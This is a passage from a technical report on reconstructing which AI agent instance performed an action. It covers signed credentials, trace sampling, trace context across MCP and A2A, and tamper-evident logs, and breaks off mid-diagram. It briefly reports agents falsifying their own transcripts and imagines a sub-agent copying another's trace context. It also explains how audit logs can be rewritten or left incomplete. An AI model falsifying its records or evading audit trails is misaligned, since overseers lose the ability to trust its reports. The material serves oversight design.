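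The token service's signature can also make a claim look more reliable than it is. A requester can state the subject in an unsigned data object, and the token service uses that value to decide what to put in the signed token. The service must authenticate the requester and check that it is allowed to get such a token, but the draft leaves the rules for this to each company. The investigator would need to know those rules before relying on `sub`.

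The draft bans complete tokens from logs to prevent theft and replay. A service may log a hash of the token, which the investigator can match with the token service's records. It may instead log the token's contents without the signature, but then nobody can verify the entry cryptographically.

The draft (version 11, dated 30 July 2026) is not yet a standard. The IETF's working group has reached consensus on it and plans to submit it in December for the next stage of approval. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes two more fields, `actor` for the agent that performs an action and `principal` for the person or system that initiated it. An `actor` field with a separate value for each instance would address the problem with A, B and C if the token service had authenticated each of them.

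### The same deletion with two sets of credentials

In another version of the example, a script in C's container requests the deletion of customer 88213 and includes a trace context from one of B's calls. Nobody recorded the arguments of B's calls, so the spans don't reveal the mismatch. If all three sub-agents use the shared credential, the tool server logs this:

```
14:07:22  caller=crm_agents  parent=6c52…  delete_customer id=88213
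```

Now suppose that each container has its own key and that the tool server accepts only requests whose signature covers the method, the address and the body. The same deletion produces this entry:

```
14:07:22  caller=run_C_4Kp9  key=e3b7…  signature=valid  parent=6c52…  delete_customer id=88213
```

In both versions, the investigator matches these entries to the database log by customer number and time.

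| Possible conclusion | With the shared credential | With one key per instance |
|---|---|---|
| The request came from one of the three sub-agents' containers | Not established, because anyone with the credential could have sent it | Yes, if the keys never left the containers |
| It came from C's container | No, and the only clue points to B | Yes, if nobody outside that container could use C's key |
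| C's model asked for the deletion | No | No |
| The employee wanted this customer deleted | No | No |

With the shared credential, the investigator would probably blame B, with no warning that this was wrong. With separate keys, the parent identifier points to B but the key points to C. The key is better evidence because C's script could have copied B's identifier from anywhere it appeared, but nothing copied from B would have let it sign with C's key. Because the two conflict, the investigator would also know to find out how C obtained B's trace context.

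Separate keys would also help if the tool server were at fault. It has the database credential, so it could delete a customer record without any request from an agent. If every legitimate deletion had a signed request on file, investigators could spot a deletion without one. The shared credential doesn't allow this check, because the tool server could write `caller=crm_agents` into its log without receiving a request.

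### Who used the key

The signature in C's log entry is valid, but several events could have produced it. C's model may have generated the deletion request. C may have run a script with effects its model had not predicted, or an intruder may have been running code in the container. The harness may have signed an incorrectly assembled request. Someone may also have copied the key and used it elsewhere. The IETF's security considerations for signed HTTP requests include key theft and signature replay.

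Keeping the key in protected storage makes it harder to copy but doesn't prevent misuse. Fett and colleagues describe a similar problem in web browsers, where malicious code inside an application can't extract the key but can use it to sign proofs. They see no feasible defence at that level except to keep such code out. The code can also prepare proofs with future timestamps for use elsewhere, unless the server requires each proof to include a recent server-chosen value. If the company moved C's key to a separate signing program outside the container, that program would still sign whatever it accepted from the container.

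Other records can narrow these possibilities. A transcript that contains the model's request to delete customer 88213 would support the first explanation. If the kernel's log shows that a Python script opened the connection to the tool server, the investigator should read the script and find out who wrote it. A connection from a machine that never hosted C would suggest a stolen key.

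## Can sampled telemetry serve as evidence?

C's signature on a deletion request helps the investigator only if the company kept the record containing it. Companies that trace busy services often deliberately discard most of their traces, a practice called sampling. *The Benefit of Hindsight* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2022) reports that Jaeger, a widely used open-source tracing program, keeps 0.1% of traces by default and that some companies keep as few as 0.001%.

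Traces are sampled mainly because of their volume. *Mint* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that one e-commerce system at Alibaba produced between 18.6 and 20.5 pebibytes of traces a day (a pebibyte is about 1.1 million gigabytes). Alibaba's five services with the most traces averaged 7,639 gigabytes a day, which would cost about $115,000 a month to store at $0.50 per gibibyte. Tracing can also slow the service. When Google traced every request on a search cluster with Dapper, response times rose by 16%, while tracing one request in 1,024 had no measurable effect.

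Engineers lose little by sampling, because a fault in a busy service usually happens again. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* states that in high-volume systems a sample of 1% or less can represent the rest very accurately. The investigator, however, needs the record of one particular job from 3 March, which the sample may not include.

### Deciding at the start or at the end

With *head sampling*, the program that starts a trace immediately decides whether to keep it. It passes that decision on in the last field of the `traceparent` header, as `01` for a recorded trace and `00` for an unrecorded one. Under the defaults in OpenTelemetry's *Tracing SDK*, every later program follows its caller's decision. If the orchestrator's harness had decided at 14:01:48 to drop the trace, neither B's harness nor the tool server would have stored a span for any of the 412 deletions.

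These defaults also let a caller switch off recording. If a script in C's container sent its request with `00`, the tool server would keep no span for it. By default, OpenTelemetry keeps every trace that a program starts, so head sampling begins only when someone configures it.

With *tail sampling*, programs send all their spans to a collector, which keeps or discards each trace after receiving most or all of it. The collector can then keep every trace with an error, an unusual delay or a chosen attribute. Zhang and colleagues estimate that tail sampling needs 100 times the collector capacity of head sampling at 1%, and in one of their tests it halved the application's throughput. All spans of a trace must also reach the same collector, and *Estimation from Partially Sampled Distributed Traces* (2021) warns that adding or removing collectors can leave traces incomplete.

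### One random number for every program

Programs that handle the same request may sample it separately. If the harness and the tool server each kept a random 1% of calls, only one call in 10,000 would survive on both sides. *Consistent probability sampling* avoids this by basing every decision on the same random number. OpenTelemetry's *TraceState* describes the procedure:

1. Read the last 14 characters of the trace identifier as a number, *R*. It lies between 0 and 2^56 − 1.
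2. Calculate a threshold, *T* = (1 − *p*) × 2^56, where *p* is the share of traces to keep.
3. Keep the span if *R* is at least *T*, and drop it otherwise.

For the clean-up job, the calculation at a rate of 1% looks like this:

```
trace identifier    5f2d9c41e8a07b36c19e04d7a2b8f365
R                   9e04d7a2b8f365    about 0.617 × 2^56
T at 1%             fd70a400000000    0.99 × 2^56
```

*R* is below *T*, so every program that samples at 1% drops the trace. A program sampling at any rate above about 38.3% would have kept it. A program with a higher rate also keeps every trace that a program with a lower rate keeps, so the harness could sample at 1% and the tool server at 10%, and the tool server would still keep its part of every trace the harness keeps.

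Each kept span carries its sampling threshold in the `tracestate` header, here as `ot=th:fd70a4`. Anyone who later reads the archive can tell from this value that each kept span represents about 100 original spans.

Consistent sampling makes all programs drop the same traces, so an investigator can't use the tool server's records to fill a gap in the harness's unless the tool server samples at a higher rate. The method's specification was also unfinished in spring 2026, when it still had the status "Development". OpenTelemetry never specified the exact algorithm of its older ratio-based sampler, so versions for different programming languages may make different sampling decisions for the same trace.

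### What a rate of 1% leaves

Sampled telemetry can give a good estimate of how many calls a company's agents made. If the agents make one million calls and the company keeps a record of each with a probability of 0.01, it will have about 10,000 records, with a standard deviation of √(1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 99.5. Multiplying the number of records by 100 gives an estimate of about one million calls, with a standard error of about 10,000, or 1%. However, the company will have no record of about 990,000 of those calls.

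Even the total is less precise when calls come in groups, as they do with agents. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) reports that a typical run produces between tens and a few hundred spans. If the million calls came from 10,000 traces of 100 calls each, the company would keep about 100 traces, with a standard deviation of about ten, and the error would rise to 10%. *Uncertainty in Aggregate Estimates from Sampled Distributed Traces* (Coehlo, Merchant and Stokely, 2012) shows how to calculate such errors when a system samples in several stages, as Google's does.

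The chance of finding B's deletions depends on how many traces they are spread over:

| Traces containing the 412 deletions | Chance that at least one survives at 1% | What the investigator would have |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | All the deletions or none |
| 40, sampled independently | 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33% | About ten deletions for each surviving trace |
| 412, sampled independently | 1 − 0.99^412, or about 98% | About four deletions, with no parent identifier leading to B's run |

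The clean-up job belongs in the first row because the orchestrator and all three sub-agents share one trace. The last row could describe a harness that failed to pass on the trace context. This failure would make it more likely that some record survived, but that record would no longer lead to B.

A trace that survives sampling is as good evidence as any other. If it shows B deleting customer 88213, the missing 99% of traces do not weaken it. But a missing trace is almost no evidence that an action didn't happen. If C had deleted customers within a single trace, there would be a 99% chance of finding no sign of it in the sampled archive, so the investigator couldn't use the archive to rule C out.

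Sampling is most likely to miss rare events entirely. If Anthropic had kept only a random 1% of its evaluation runs, it would have had about a 6% chance of keeping at least one of the six affected runs.

### Harmful actions that succeed quickly

A tail sampling rule that keeps errors would not have matched B's deletions, because each returned a normal result in about a second. A rule that keeps slow traces would not have helped much either. OpenTelemetry's version measures a trace from its earliest start to its latest end, so a limit of five seconds, which might suit web pages, would keep nearly every agent run and barely reduce the data stored. An operator would probably raise the limit until ordinary runs fell below it, and B's run would likely fall below it too, since it looked ordinary and was shorter than A's and C's.

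*Gleaner* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trace that has a success status and a normal response time, but whose log contains a serious configuration error. Most samplers would discard it. The paper's sampler also reads log messages, and gives a trace five points for each failed span, two for each error message, one for each warning and more for an unusual delay. The deletions would have scored zero, because nothing in them was an error.

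Gleaner also tries to keep rare kinds of trace, but it describes each trace as a set of event pairs and counts repeated pairs only once. A run that deleted 412 customers could therefore look identical to one that deleted three.

A company could instead configure the collector to keep every trace that contains `delete_customer`. This is the right kind of rule, but agents may run too long for it to work. By default, OpenTelemetry's *Tail Sampling Processor* (2026) waits 30 seconds before it decides whether to keep a trace, but the clean-up job lasted nearly 11 minutes. The processor would have decided at around 14:03, when it had received only some early searches. It applies the same decision to later spans for as long as it stores that decision, so it could have dropped the deletions along with the searches. If it no longer stored the decision, it would have treated the deletions as a new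 trace and might have kept them without the searches.

The operator can set a longer wait, but by default the processor holds only 50,000 traces and removes the oldest to make room for new ones. With a 15-minute wait, if more than about 55 new traces arrived each second, the processor would remove some before deciding whether to keep them.

Over 30 days at Alibaba, 27.17% of engineers' searches for traces failed because of sampling, even though the company combined head and tail sampling. In one case, analysts needed requests from four days earlier, and nobody could have known in advance which ones they would want. Engineers probably look up failed and slow requests more often than others, and tail sampling is more likely to keep those, so searches for quick, successful deletions could fail much more often.

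Zhang and colleagues propose *retroactive sampling*, in which every machine holds its recent trace data in memory and sends it to the collector only after a program detects a symptom such as an error. They consider it sufficient to hold tens of seconds of data. In the example, the symptom was missing customers, which a person noticed nine days later, when the trace data would no longer have been in memory.

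### Losses that nobody chose

A company that keeps 100% of its traces can still lose spans on the way to the collector:

| Cause | OpenTelemetry's setting | Possible effect on 3 March |
|---|---|---|
| Full queue | A program holds up to 2,048 finished spans by default and drops any more | If the collector is unreachable, the latest deletions go missing |
| Crash before sending | By default, spans may wait up to five seconds between exports | The last seconds before the container disappears are lost |
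| Too many links | 128 links per span by default | A batch query for 412 requests loses 284 links, perhaps including all three to C |
| Oversized trace | The operator can set a maximum | The collector drops a long run with full prompts |
| Long attribute values | The operator can set a maximum | A list of customer numbers breaks off partway |

Developers can prevent some of these losses. The harness can send its waiting spans before the container shuts down, although this doesn't help in a sudden crash. According to *batch_span_processor.go*, OpenTelemetry's Go version has a setting that makes a program wait when the queue is full. This prevents spans from being lost at the queue, but a collector failure can then hold up the agents.

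Some losses are easier to notice than others. An investigator may learn that 284 links are missing, because OpenTelemetry requires its software to make the number of discarded links available, but there is no such count for spans lost in a crash.

### Reasons to sample anyway

Besides saving money, sampling protects privacy, because a company that keeps 1% of its traces stores far fewer customer details that an intruder could steal. It can also make faults easier to find. In tests by Yang and colleagues with 161 planted faults and over 1.4 million traces, programs that search for the cause of a fault were more accurate with a 1% sample chosen by the sampler Gleaner than with all the data. This is good evidence for using sampling in debugging. However, Gleaner favoured abnormal traces and the task was to diagnose system faults, so the result doesn't carry over to finding out which of three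 healthy sub-agents deleted a record.

Cost is also a weaker reason to sample traces from agents than from web services. OpenTelemetry suggests sampling for companies that produce 1,000 or more traces a second, and advises against it for those that produce a few dozen small traces or fewer, or that have a legal duty to keep everything. *Sampling Strategies for Distributed Systems Observability*, from MLflow, an open-source project for building AI applications, recommends sampling for most production systems but advises against it for calls to language models and agents. Shah and Kathrotia estimate half a terabyte a day for a million agent runs, which would cost about $7,000 a month at the price Huang and colleagues used. Recording full prompts and screenshots would cost far more.

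### Keeping every change and sampling the rest

Companies can compromise by recording every action that changes something, such as a deletion, a payment or a sent message, and sampling everything else. OpenTelemetry's documentation gives a similar configuration for an online shop, which keeps all checkouts, no health checks and 10% of other requests. Each child span is kept or dropped with its parent.

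With that configuration, the company would lose the clean-up job's deletions nine times in ten, even if deletions were on the list of things to keep, because the rules are applied only when a trace begins. When this trace began at 14:01:48, it showed only an orchestrator starting work on duplicates, and the deletions came later.

The rule therefore has to apply to each span separately. *Trace Sampling 2.0* (2025) proposes span-level sampling as a general alternative to keeping or discarding whole traces. But if the company kept only the deletion spans, all 412 would refer to a discarded parent, `3e91`. It should also keep the span that records the start and end of each agent run. There were only four of these on 3 March, and they would link each deletion to B and the orchestrator. Alternatively, the company can write each change to a separate audit record that identifies the instance, and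 sample the traces as it likes.

Mint, a system by Huang and colleagues, is another compromise. It splits each trace into a pattern shared by many traces and the values that vary. It keeps the patterns for all traces but the values only for sampled ones, which cut storage to 2.7% of the original volume. For an unsampled clean-up job, the pattern might show that the job included deletions, but the customer numbers and B's instance identifier would probably have been discarded.

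All of these compromises depend on someone classifying actions correctly in advance. In the version of the example where A's faulty list caused the deletions, A only searched the database and wrote a temporary file. A rule meant to protect customer records would classify both steps as harmless and sample them at 1%. The investigator could prove that B deleted the records but would almost certainly have no evidence that A's list was wrong.

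Reading can also do harm by itself. In the Australian case, an agent got into non-public files, and under a rule that keeps only changes, this could have been treated as routine. A tool's classification can also go out of date. If a developer later gave `find_matches` an option to merge obvious duplicates, the tool would change records while the company still listed it as a search. No fixed label would be right for a tool that runs shell commands, since some commands only read data and others change it.

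A company can reduce these errors by keeping records of all calls to unclassified tools and to tools that run code. It could also use retroactive sampling triggered by the deletion. The first call to `delete_customer` would then make every machine send what it still had of the trace, including A's searches. The machines would have to store several minutes of trace data instead of tens of seconds, which should be feasible if a run produces only a few hundred spans.

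The safest option is to postpone the choice. OpenTelemetry mentions sending unsampled data to low-cost storage in case someone needs it later. Engineers would still work with a small sample. On 12 March, the investigator could retrieve A's list from the cheaper store if it kept data for more than nine days.

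## Where the trail breaks between vendors and tool servers

A company can store every span its own programs produce and still have nothing from programs that other organisations run. In the example so far, the company ran its own tool server. In this variant, an outside vendor runs both the customer database and the tool server, and the removal of one customer crosses five boundaries:

1. B's harness sends B's context to a model provider, and the model's reply requests the deletion of customer 88213.
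2. The harness sends that call to the vendor's tool server.
3. The tool server asks an outside service whether the customer's address still exists.
4. B asks another organisation's agent, at a mailing company, to stop sending the customer catalogues.
5. The tool server puts the deletion of the customer's stored documents in a queue, and a worker program carries it out at 02:00 the next morning.

| Boundary | Identifiers that can cross | Who may drop them | What the company can still see | What the other side can still see |
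|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness to model provider | Trace context going out, the provider's reply identifier coming back | The provider or the harness | Its request and the reply | The same text, under the company's account |
| Harness to tool server | Trace context | The harness, a gateway or the tool server | B's call and the answer | A call with the company's credential |
| Tool server to address service | Trace context | The tool server or the service | Nothing | A request from the vendor's account |
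| B to the mailing company's agent | Trace context, task identifier | Either side, or a program in between | B's message and the result | The task, but not what led to it |
| Queue to worker | Trace context stored with the job | Whoever writes, stores or reads the job | Nothing | A job run under the worker's account |

At the first boundary, the most useful identifier is the one the provider returns with each reply. If the provider also logs it, the provider can find the matching entry later, even if it ignores `traceparent`. The harness only has to store that identifier next to B's own. The outgoing trace context depends more on the provider's cooperation. W3C describes how an outside service could use the recording flag in `traceparent` to keep records of the requests its caller has marked, but the company would still have to ask for those records.

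### How MCP carries the trace context

MCP clients can also call a tool server on the same machine through local pipes, which have no HTTP headers to carry a trace context. A client can pass a context in an environment variable when it starts the server, but the server would keep that value for all later calls. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), part of the specification of 28 July 2026, advises clients against tying the server's lifetime to one task or conversation, and lets them mix unrelated requests on one connection. If A, B and C shared a local tool server, a context set at startup would put all their calls under the same parent.

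Over HTTP, each MCP call could carry the trace context in its own header, but the harness would then need a separate method for pipes. Putting the context in the message's `_meta` field works for both. MCP messages use JSON-RPC, a simple format for calling functions in another program.

Some developers, including those of the official C# kit, already put the trace context there. They could have chosen different names for it, so a Model Context Protocol proposal, SEP-414, set common ones. According to the proposal, a name such as `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent` would break traces because other software looks for plain `traceparent`. The specification now reserves `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage` as an exception to its rule on prefixes. Clients don't have to send these values, but any they send must follow W3C's formats. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the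 addition as a minor change in the July version.

Under that version, B's harness might send this (invented) request:

```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,                              ← B may reuse 7 after the reply
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "delete_customer",
    "arguments": {"id": 88213},         ← also in the database log
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
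      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
        {"name": "crm-cleanup", "version": "2.3.0"},   ← same for A, B and C
      "traceparent":                    ← leads to B's span for this call
        "00-5f2d9c41e8a07b36c19e04d7a2b8f365-6c52e1f0937ab84d-01",
      "baggage": "instance=B"           ← readable label, if the vendor logs it
    }
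  }
}
```

The request number can't replace the trace context. It only has to differ from the sender's other unanswered requests, so C could also have a request 7. The protocol also doesn't verify `clientInfo`, which the sender fills in itself.

The July version also removed the session identifier that earlier versions put in an HTTP header. A company could have used that identifier for the kind of session list described under lineage records. Now a server that needs to connect several calls has to issue its own handle, which the client passes as an ordinary argument. A company that relied on session identifiers for attribution needs a substitute, such as the trace context or a separate credential for each instance. Model Context Protocol is also phasing out its own logging feature, and OpenTelemetry is one suggested replacement.

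### What the official software kits do with it

Most developers produce these messages with a software development kit (SDK), a library that handles the protocol for them. The official SDKs differ in how they treat the trace context.

The Python SDK creates spans. *Add basic OpenTelemetry tracing for client and server requests* (Kludex, 2026) describes the change, which the project adopted on 31 March. For B's call, the client would record a span named `MCP send tools/call delete_customer`. The server would read the context from `_meta` and record `MCP handle tools/call delete_customer` as its child. Kludex lists two attributes, the method and the request number, and neither would supply the customer number. The SDK records nothing until a developer configures OpenTelemetry.

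According to Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*, the Ruby SDK only passes the trace context values unchanged to the tool's code, where a developer has to hand them to a tracing library. The SDK itself doesn't depend on OpenTelemetry. The code change behind this, *Support W3C Trace Context Propagation via _meta per SEP-414*, follows the TypeScript SDK's approach.

If the vendor built its tool server with the Ruby SDK and added no tracing code, the server would receive B's `traceparent` intact but discard it when the call ended. The vendor could truthfully say that its server supports SEP-414, yet the investigator would find no trace on that server. Langfuse's *MCP Tracing* notes that MCP clients and servers produce separate traces by default.

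A call can also go ahead without its trace context. In Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, if the client fails to add the context, it logs the error and sends the call anyway, so that a telemetry fault doesn't stop the agent's work. This is reasonable for debugging, but an audit gateway that refuses deletions it can't record does the opposite.

The vendor's tool server contacts the address service over ordinary HTTP, so the trace context has to move again, from `_meta` to a header. Another MCP proposal, SEP-2028, deals with this kind of forwarding. If the tool server doesn't forward the trace context, the address service receives a request from the vendor's account with nothing in it that refers to B or the company.

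### Between agents

The Agent Client Protocol connects agents to the programs people use them through, such as code editors. Cole (2025) proposed reserving the same three names in its `_meta` field so that the same tracing code would work for both protocols. Otherwise, one side might write `traceparent` while the other looked for `otel.traceparent`. The rule is a recommendation, and the project marked the proposal as completed on 3 June 2026.

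The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard for agents that different organisations may run. In A2A's terms, these agents are "opaque" because they can work together without sharing their memory, plans or tools. Version 1.0.0 defines identifiers for tasks and messages, and an optional one for a group of related tasks. The standard parameters it lists for requests are the protocol version and the extensions in use, and do not include a trace context. *Enterprise Implementation of A2A* says that clients and servers "should" use HTTP headers such as W3C's for trace context. It also advises both sides to log the task identifier and the trace context.

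Software for A2A does not always follow this advice. AG2's *Tracing Remote Agents* uses the `traceparent` header, while Splunk puts the context in the message's metadata. If B's harness used one method and the mailing company's agent checked only for the other, both companies would have working traces, but the traces would not be connected. Aion has published an A2A extension that sets common rules for the three values, but it helps only if both sides support it.

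A program that relays requests can also lose the trace context. In kagent, a system for running agents on clusters of machines, the controller dropped HTTP headers, including `traceparent`, when it passed requests to an agent. A code change that syn-zhu proposed in *fix* (2026) would send requests around the controller and configure the receiving agents to read `traceparent`.

Google's *A2A Extensions* describes a different remedy, in which the called agent returns a list of its calls to tools and other agents. Those agents' own lists can be nested inside it. The company could then learn what the mailing company's agent did without access to the mailing company's systems, but it would have no independent record to check the agent's account against.

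### Work from a queue

By the time the worker deletes the customer's documents at 02:00, B's container has been gone for more than eleven hours. *Distributed Tracing Across Agent Service Boundaries* (tianpan.co, 2026) points out that the trace continues only if the tool server stores `traceparent` with the job and the worker reads it. Otherwise, the vendor can see that its own worker deleted the documents, but may have to infer from the customer number which call caused the deletion.

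The trail can also break when an agent answers late. An A2A agent can report progress on a long task by sending a new web request to an address that the client supplied. Aion's extension advises servers not to return the trace context in their responses, so the company can't count on getting it back. The harness should store the task identifier with B's instance identifier as soon as the task begins.

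### Restarting a trace on purpose

Some organisations end the trace at their boundary even though all their software could continue it. They ignore incoming trace identifiers or replace outgoing ones, so each side has a separate trace.

Security is one reason the trail breaks between vendors and tool servers. W3C warns that `tracestate` may reveal which monitoring software the caller uses, and that an attacker could use this to prepare a larger attack. An outside service also has little reason to trust the identifiers it receives.

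Confidentiality is another reason the trail breaks. If every request had the same trace identifier, the address service could tell that 412 enquiries belonged to one job and might guess who was behind them. Baggage can reveal more than the trace identifier does. Kube Agentic Networking, a project for running agents on Kubernetes, proposes using baggage to carry the identifier of the user who delegated authority. That would help an investigator inside the company, but the vendor could also learn which employee ordered the clean-up.

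If the vendor recorded every request that arrived with the recording flag set, its customers would also control how much data it had to store, and therefore its costs. W3C notes that a malicious caller could overload a service with tracing work or run up its tracing bill.

The arguments about cost and baggage are strong, especially for a vendor with thousands of customers. The privacy argument is weaker for `traceparent`, which contains only random numbers and a few flags. W3C calls those privacy concerns "theoretical rather than practical" and recommends restarting traces as little as possible, for example only for authentication requests to or from external services. Langfuse, however, considers separate traces useful when different teams manage the client and the server.

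A restart doesn't have to break the trail if someone records it. The vendor can begin a new trace and store B's `traceparent` as a span link or in an audit record. The company can also have a gateway replace the trace identifier with a new random one for every outgoing call, so that the vendor can't use the identifiers to group the calls. If the gateway keeps a table of old and new identifiers, with one row for each of the 412 deletions, the investigator can still match each call.

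### Joining records without a shared identifier

If no trace context crossed the border, the investigator has to compare what the two logs contain:

- *Request numbers.* A number that the vendor or model provider created and returned can identify one entry exactly, but only if the harness stored it with the instance. An MCP vendor could return such a number in the `_meta` field of its result.
- *Hashes of the request.* Equal hashes show that both sides recorded the same content. The two companies should agree on a standard layout and leave out `_meta`, which a gateway may alter. Two identical calls still have the same hash.
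- *Credentials.* A shared credential narrows the search to the company. A separate credential for each instance narrows it to B.
- *Times.* These are useful once the investigator has estimated the difference between the two clocks.

Several weak clues can be convincing together, as when OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations in July 2026. But an investigator who has to tell three sub-agents apart needs a more exact match.

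### Two identical calls in one second

In another variant, B and C both ask the vendor to delete customer 90417 within the same second. They use the same credential, and the hashes match. The vendor's first entry shows a deletion, and its second shows that the record was already gone. The harness recorded the calls but not their results.

| Log | Entry | Request | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's harness | B | Sent 14:08:31.20 | Received 14:08:31.62 |
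| Company's harness | C | Sent 14:08:31.35 | Received 14:08:31.70 |
| Vendor's tool server | First, one record deleted | Received 14:08:33.41 | Sent 14:08:33.52 |
| Vendor's tool server | Second, no record found | Received 14:08:33.49 | Sent 14:08:33.60 |

The vendor's clock is clearly ahead. To find out by how much, the investigator uses a call that has only one possible match. Eleven seconds earlier, at 14:08:20.10, the harness sent a different deletion, and it received the reply at 14:08:20.50. The vendor logged the request at 14:08:22.30 and its reply at 14:08:22.40. The vendor can't have received the request before the harness sent it, so its clock is at most 2.20 seconds ahead. The harness can't have received the reply before the vendor sent it, so the vendor's clock is at least 1.90 seconds ahead.

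The same reasoning gives a range for each way of pairing the entries. For example, C sent its request at 31.35, so it can match the vendor's first entry, at 33.41, only if the vendor's clock is no more than 2.06 seconds ahead.

```
B is first, C is second:   possible if the clock is 1.90 to 2.14 seconds ahead
C is first, B is second:   possible if the clock is 1.98 to 2.06 seconds ahead
```

Both ranges fall between 1.90 and 2.20, so either B or C could have deleted the customer. The investigator has no reason to assume that every clock difference is equally probable, so the range for B being three times as wide doesn't make B three times as likely. Another unambiguous call with a faster reply might help. If it showed the clock was between 2.08 and 2.12 seconds ahead, only the first pairing would remain, and B would be responsible.

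Without such a call, the correct entry in the investigator's report is "B or C". ExecWeave would also leave such a link unresolved. A stored result or a request number from the vendor would have shown which one it was.

A single instance may also produce identical entries. If an HTTP connection breaks before the MCP reply arrives, the client has to resend the request with a new ID. If the harness had logged only one call for customer 90417, the vendor's two entries might have been a first attempt and a retry.

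### Who should keep the joint trail

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) defines auditability as the principle that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, during a run and afterwards. It leaves the joint trail across vendors and tool servers to whoever operates the orchestration layer.

This suits the example because the company runs the orchestrator, so it is best placed to know that A, B and C were separate instances. It can store the vendor's request numbers and the mailing company's task identifier with the right instance. The vendor can't match requests to instances using a shared credential, and the address service may not know the company exists.

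The answer is less clear once another organisation's agent starts its own sub-agents, because the mailing company would then operate an orchestration layer too. Each company could have a coherent trail on its own side, but neither would be clearly responsible for connecting the two. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that practices for multi-agent systems are less settled than others and that no single party can secure agents alone.

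The orchestration operator also has a conflict of interest, because its own conduct may be in dispute. If the company alone kept the joint trail, it could blame the vendor for the missing customers, and the vendor would have little evidence to dispute the claim. Both sides therefore need their own records of each call.

Legal requirements to keep logs don't ensure that logs from different companies can be matched. Bengio and colleagues cite Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events. Two companies could each keep such a log without sharing any identifiers.

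The orchestration operator could keep an index while every organisation keeps its own detailed records. Each row of the index would contain the instance, the outgoing trace context and the request number the other side returned. The company's contract could require the vendor to log the incoming context, return a request number and supply matching entries for an agreed period. An investigator could then ask for 412 entries by number without seeing the vendor's whole log.

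## Can the record be altered or left incomplete without anyone noticing?

Even with every surviving entry about the deletions in hand, the investigator has to ask whether the entries are still as they were on 3 March, and whether there were once more of them. In the version of the example with an audit gateway, its log could have failed in four ways:

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| An entry changed later | On 10 March, someone replaces `run_B_7Qm2` with `run_C_4Kp9` |
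| An entry deleted | Someone removes the entries for 32 deletions |
| An entry never written | B connects directly to the database, so the gateway has nothing to record |
| An entry false from the start | A bug makes the gateway write B's identifier for a call from C |

Cryptography can expose a changed or deleted log entry, because there was an original to compare the log with. It cannot expose an entry that was never recorded, which has no original, or one that was already false when recorded, like the entries that agents falsified in their own transcripts in July 2026.

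### Hash chains

In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Here are three invented entries, with hashes shortened to four characters:

| Entry | Content | Hash of the previous entry | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B deletes customer 88213 | `0000` | `9a41` |
| 2 | B deletes customer 88340 | `9a41` | `c7e2` |
| 3 | B deletes customer 88502 | `c7e2` | `15bd` |

Each entry's hash covers its content and the previous entry's hash. If someone changes "B" to "C" in entry 2, that entry's hash becomes, say, `62f0`. Entry 3 still contains the old hash, `c7e2`, so a program that recomputes the chain finds a mismatch. Removing entry 2 also causes a mismatch, because entry 3 then refers to a hash that no entry has.

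But anyone who can write to the whole log can repair the chain. They put `62f0` into entry 3 and recompute that entry's hash, which becomes `d908`. The three entries are then consistent again, and the log contains no trace of the change. Only a copy of `15bd` kept somewhere else would expose it.

*BioFirewall* (2026) describes a system that screens genetic designs produced by AI agents for biological risks. It acknowledges that the system's hash-chained log exposes accidental damage and tampering by ordinary users, but not a rewrite by an administrator. Deleting the newest entries is an easier attack. If someone deleted the last of three entries, the first two would still form a valid chain. To detect this, BioFirewall's checking program can compare the log with a latest hash and an entry count stored elsewhere.

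Keyed hashes make it harder for an attacker to repair the chain after altering an entry, because the attacker would also need the key. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports a test of such a chain on ten-entry logs. The test ran 100 trials of each of five kinds of tampering, including deleting a middle entry and forging the first one, and the check detected all 500 cases. The mathematics predicts this result for an attacker without the key, so the test mainly confirms that the program works. None of the trials removed entries from the end of the log. The key is also likely to be on the machine that writes the log, where an intruder could find it.

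### Erasing old keys

Bellare and Yee addressed the stolen key in 1997 with a property called forward integrity: an intruder who breaks in today can't alter yesterday's entries without detection. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998), achieve it by changing the key after every entry. On the gateway, their method would work like this:

1. The gateway creates a secret starting key, A0, and sends a copy to a trusted machine.
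2. For each new entry, it extends the hash chain and uses the current key to compute a code over the newest hash.
3. It hashes the current key to produce the next one, so A1 = hash(A0), A2 = hash(A1), and so on.
4. It erases the old key.

Each entry's key is a hash of the previous key, and a hash can't be reversed. An intruder who takes over the gateway at 14:08, after entry 300, finds the key for entry 301 and can compute all the later keys, but not the key for entry 300 or any before it. They can delete earlier entries but can't forge replacements. The trusted machine can compute every key from the starting key, A0, so it will detect the damage when it next receives the log. A finished log also needs a closing entry made with the right key, so the intruder can't pass off a shortened log as complete.

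From 14:08 onwards, the gateway writes whatever the intruder wants, and Schneier and Kelsey say that no security measure can protect those entries. The method also fails if an old key survives, for example in a snapshot of the gateway's memory. Anyone with A0 can forge the entire log. If the company runs the trusted machine, the method protects the company against intruders but gives a customer little reason to believe the log.

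Schneier and Kelsey see no need for any of this when the logging machine has a fast, reliable and permanent connection to the trusted machine, because it can send each entry as it is created. A gateway in a data centre usually has such a connection. Evolving keys are more useful for machines that are often offline, or when the log server is briefly unreachable.

### Merkle trees

To check one entry in a hash chain, an auditor has to read every entry between it and the latest hash. For a log of 80 million events, that could mean reading 800 megabytes of data, according to *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009). The paper's design, which arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree, needs about 3 kilobytes.

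A Merkle tree combines hashes in pairs until only one is left, the root. With eight entries, it looks like this:

```
                        root
            ┌────────────┴────────────┐
          h1234                     h5678
       ┌────┴────┐               ┌────┴────┐
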